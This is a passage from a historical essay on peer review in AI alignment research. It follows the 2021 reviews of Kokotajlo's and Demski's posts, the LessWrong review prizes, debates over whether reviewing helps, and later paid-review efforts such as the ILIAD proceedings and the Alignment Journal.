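The reviewers had more to check in Kokotajlo's post than in Demski's. Kokotajlo argued for a conclusion about timelines, so they could ask which premises it needed. They misread one, but his correction led to a detailed dispute about probabilities. With Demski's agenda, they could ask whether the example fitted, whether the terms were clear, and whether the problems were new and important, but they had no result to confirm or refute. The quantilizer model was the closest thing to a result, and they discussed where it belonged more than whether it worked.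 Collman argued for reviewing agendas on the grounds that reviewers can examine their assumptions. This seems right in principle, since one of the agenda's assumptions is that safety requires learning at every level, but the commenter from the newsletter examined that assumption more closely than the reviewers did.

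## How the project was judged afterwards and what followed

The review of Demski's agenda, from June 2021, was the second and apparently the last. Shimi, Collman and Perret do not seem to have published guidelines, a reason for stopping or a conclusion about peer review. They still write on the series page that they "are reviewing posts", so the project probably lapsed without anyone deciding to end it. They had planned to ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, but there is no sign that they reported any answers.

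Shimi moved on to the related problem of helping new research get started. His replies in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies* describe an incubator he ran at Conjecture for people with new conceptual approaches to alignment. He also kept reviewing posts, but alone and much more briefly. One was a post by Andrew Critch on how many interacting AI systems could cause disaster without any one of them taking over. Shimi called it one of the most important posts ever written on AI doom scenarios, but said some of its assumptions were unconvincing. When another user asked which, he named Critch's assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available.

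### The LessWrong 2021 Review

Shimi wrote that assessment for the LessWrong annual review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. Between late 2022 and early 2023, users considered posts from 2021 and nominated both Kokotajlo's post on computing power and the 2021 review of it.

Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team awarded prizes to reviewers because he thought in-depth reviewing was a lot of work for little reward. He generally gave $50 for a review with some specific reasons and $100 for a serious attempt to evaluate a post. By the time he published *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* in January 2023, he had awarded $4,425, with no single prize above $200. He wrote that nobody had yet produced a particularly in-depth review during that phase, and offered $300 to $1,000 for very comprehensive ones. His examples of extensive reviewing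 were all separate posts from the previous year or two, including the one by Shimi, Collman and Perret.

Arnold recommended reading their review in full. He mostly appreciated how it dug into the details of Kokotajlo's examples. For instance, the reviewers had asked why one scenario used a GPT-7 and not a GPT-8 or GPT-9. They knew of no convincing reason to expect a larger model to be good at a task where GPT-3 had barely improved on earlier systems. The scenario therefore needed tasks where GPT-3 had already made a leap, and Kokotajlo had supplied that step only through a link. Arnold also credited the three with trying to start a peer-review process that would extend beyond this one post.

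He was leaning towards a retroactive prize of $400 to $1,000 for the review but hadn't settled on an amount. It is unclear whether he ever paid it. His list of totals shows $175 for Shimi, the amount Shimi earned for two short reviews of other posts, and nothing for Collman or Perret.

### Kokotajlo's complaint

Kokotajlo replied that he felt "some dismay" at seeing the review on Arnold's list. He respected the reviewers, felt honoured that they had taken the time, and did not object to Arnold paying them. But he thought they had missed the point of his post, and Arnold's praise suggested to him that readers were still learning about the post from people who had misunderstood it.

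Kokotajlo wrote that his main aim had been to focus the timelines debate on whether +12 OOMs would be enough, and his secondary aim had been to support his own answer with the five scenarios. Neither aim required anyone to obtain that much computing power. Arnold had also quoted the reviewers' objection that most of the hardware progress in Cotra's forecast depended on technologies that did not yet work. Kokotajlo thought this repeated the same mistake, since he was not predicting that anyone would build such hardware.

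He also blamed himself. He had relied on readers knowing Cotra's model, and he wrote that he should have said more about why confidence in +12 OOMs shortens timelines. After talking with Shimi in 2021, he had written a separate document, the "Master Argument", which explains the model and makes that case. He still wondered how several careful readers could have misunderstood a post he had thought was so clear.

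The reviewers had made a claim about what the post's relevance depended on, and Arnold conceded that it "isn't a fair characterization of what you wrote". He said that recommending a review meant he had got something out of it, not that he endorsed all of it. He also said reviewers should sometimes write things authors dislike. Kokotajlo later said he strongly supported rewarding people for reviews, Shimi's group in particular.

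Kokotajlo was right about the premise, as Shimi had already accepted in 2021. Kokotajlo's broader complaint goes a little too far. The reviewers spent more of the review on something else, but they did praise him for turning a vague disagreement into a question people could answer, which is close to what he called his main contribution.

The exchange also showed that the format made it easy for readers to miss corrections, especially if they had little time. Kokotajlo had corrected the error in the comments almost two years earlier, but the review still contained the original claim. Arnold wrote that ideally he would have read more of that discussion before recommending the review.

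### Two other readings of the same post

Arnold gave his largest prize for a single review, $200, to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose review of Kokotajlo's post made him feel he understood its point for the first time. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computing power it would need. Nostalgebraist valued the post for asking instead what people could build with a given amount. The usual question assumes that the imagined technology would be a sensible use of the resources, when people might be able to use them to build something better or achieve the same result more easily.

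Nostalgebraist was much less impressed by the scenarios, which describe a project's inputs but not its results. Amp(GPT-7), for example, includes an evolutionary search over ways of organising copies of the model, with a population of about 50,000 evolving over about 50,000 steps. Nostalgebraist calculated that a similar search on GPT-3's budget could manage a population of about 1,600 over about 1,600 steps. Both numbers sound large, and Kokotajlo gave readers no way to tell what the bigger search would achieve that the smaller one wouldn't.

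This may be the most useful criticism anyone made of the scenarios, and Kokotajlo agreed with it. He was less sure about the rest of the review. The question nostalgebraist admired was not quite the one Kokotajlo considered central, though he acknowledged that the two might be equivalent. He thought Zach Stein-Perlman, whose shorter review earned $50, had understood the post best. So Arnold's prizes didn't reflect how well a reviewer had understood the author. That isn't necessarily a fault, since readers can learn things from a post that its author didn't intend to teach.

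### Would reviewers catch anything?

Oliver Habryka tried to extend the annual review to the alignment field that same January. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, he wrote that many people had told him they wanted more review in the field. He had hesitated to set up anything official, partly because researchers shared so few assumptions that common standards would be hard to create. The annual review already had software, voters and 88 nominated alignment posts, so he suggested using it to test review in the field. He did not mention the 2021 project.

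Rohin Shah, one of the researchers Habryka had named, had often complained that alignment work was confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he doubted that review would help. He wrote that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix those faults, and he didn't expect them to.

A commenter replied that reviewers don't need to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. For example, suppose an author finds 80 of the 100 errors in a draft, and a weaker reviewer would find only 50. The reviewer should find around 10 of the remaining 20 if the two tend to miss different errors, but none if the reviewer spots only errors that are obvious to everyone. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case but still did not expect reviewers to catch the problems.

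Each side can cite an example from the 2021 review. The reviewers based their main criticism on a misreading, the kind of failure Shah feared, but Shimi's follow-up question about +6 OOMs exposed a gap in Kokotajlo's post.

Shah also predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, and neglect the details. He thought this partly because comments on the two sites seldom engaged well with details, and because typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge technical papers. Another commenter suggested splitting each review into separate sections on importance and details. Shah answered that academic reviewers already put most of their effort into the details, and that how well a scheme worked would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent and what they got for it. Shimi, Collman and Perret had at least set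 aside time to read whole posts, and Arnold valued their review for its details.

Shah wanted detailed reviews from good reviewers. He compared them to AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges. A competent review identifies a paper's weak points, so the reader can weigh the objections as a judge would, without having to find them alone. He found big-picture reviews less useful because they usually repeated arguments he already knew.

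### The cost of good reviewers

A member of the LessWrong team wasn't confident that in-depth reviewing was the best use of time for someone like Shah. Shah already gave authors private feedback, and guessed that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He suspected that his existing public reviews were worth little to anyone except the authors.

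If he was right about the tenfold effort, that is a serious argument against the 2021 format, though more against publishing the whole discussion than against reviewing itself. Reviewers could write to the author privately and publish only a short summary for other readers.

The member of the LessWrong team also thought that detailed reviews might help most soon after publication, and broader assessments a couple of years later. This seems sensible, since a yearly event is a poor way to catch errors before other people build on them. Kokotajlo could also still explain his reasoning while the argument was fresh, whereas participants in the annual review could consider whether anyone had found the post useful.

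Farquhar proposed a journal that would pay for careful reviews. It would reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. At existing venues, four months counted as good. The journal would use structured review forms, rank papers by importance and quality, and accept simple document formats. In his ideal version, prediction markets would estimate each paper's eventual impact, and reviews by successful forecasters would count for more.

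Another commenter wanted the money to pay for reviews on the existing sites, thinking a separate journal would divide researchers' attention. Someone else had heard several people suggest journals or conferences before, and thought nothing had come of these suggestions mostly because everyone was busy.

### Conference proceedings with paid reviewers

The organisers of ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment, started a publication, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) described in *Proceedings of ILIAD* as meant to bridge the gap between the Alignment Forum and academia. Its first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The organisers then opened submissions for a second issue, tied to the August 2025 conference, ODYSSEY.

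For ODYSSEY, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's content, strengths and weaknesses. With about two and a half reviews per paper, reviewing cost around $850 a paper. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts, although the organisers had worried there would be. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. It is hard to tell how payment affected this, since the reviewers also had a conference deadline and there was no unpaid group for comparison.

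One of the published examples is Daniel Herrmann's review of a paper by Abram Demski, whose agenda was the subject of the second review in 2021. The paper is about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski defines what makes a decision problem fair and gives conditions under which an agent using the theory has no reason to modify itself. Herrmann explains both results, then warns that the formalism is dense, that the theorems need strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed. He also says who should find the paper worthwhile. Shimi had wanted reviews to help people navigate the field, and this one does so in a few paragraphs.

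### The Alignment Journal

In early 2026, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a permanent journal in the post *An Alignment Journal*. Someone replying in the comments called the ILIAD conferences a precursor. No known source credits the 2021 reviews as an influence, so any resemblance may only reflect the same needs.

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out the planned features that April. They expected to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn a base fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. The reviewer would also earn $100 for each week saved before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. Riedel and colleagues considered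 an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

The journal plans to keep the discussion between authors and reviewers confidential. Its founders thought public review made people less honest and more defensive, and left readers with a meandering conversation in which some disagreements are resolved only later. Kokotajlo's case fits that description well. A reviewer abstract should avoid the problem, because the reviewer writes it after the discussion and the authors see it before publication. Authors who can't accept the wording can withdraw their paper. The journal also plans to publish reviewers' names by default once it accepts a paper.

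Authors choose to submit to the journal, so the objection that the 2021 project should have asked permission mostly does not apply to it. But the journal plans to announce papers while they are under review, so that interested researchers can volunteer as reviewers. If a paper is never published, people can infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it. The founders reported hearing considerably more support for this plan than opposition to it.

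In September 2026, the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It had eight senior editors, and Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving were among its advisers. The founders have promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, but none seem to be available yet.

The journal has a narrower scope than the 2021 project. Its editors want theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", and plan to reject agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Kokotajlo's post would probably not qualify, because it forecasts when TAI will arrive instead of explaining how AI systems work. Demski's agenda might, if the editors considered its conceptual contribution strong enough. The narrow scope is understandable for a new journal that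 needs academic credibility, but it leaves much of the Forum's influential writing without formal review.

### Help from AI

The shortage of reviewers' time may matter less if AI can do some of the work. The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers use AI, and may give them a specialised AI report after they submit their own, so that it doesn't shape their first impressions. The founders point to an experiment at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and their advantages in finding technical errors were among the largest. The AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said an AI review had changed their evaluation.

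In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. The AAAI-26 results suggest that AI may help first with the detailed checking Shah wanted, while people still have to judge which research is worth doing.
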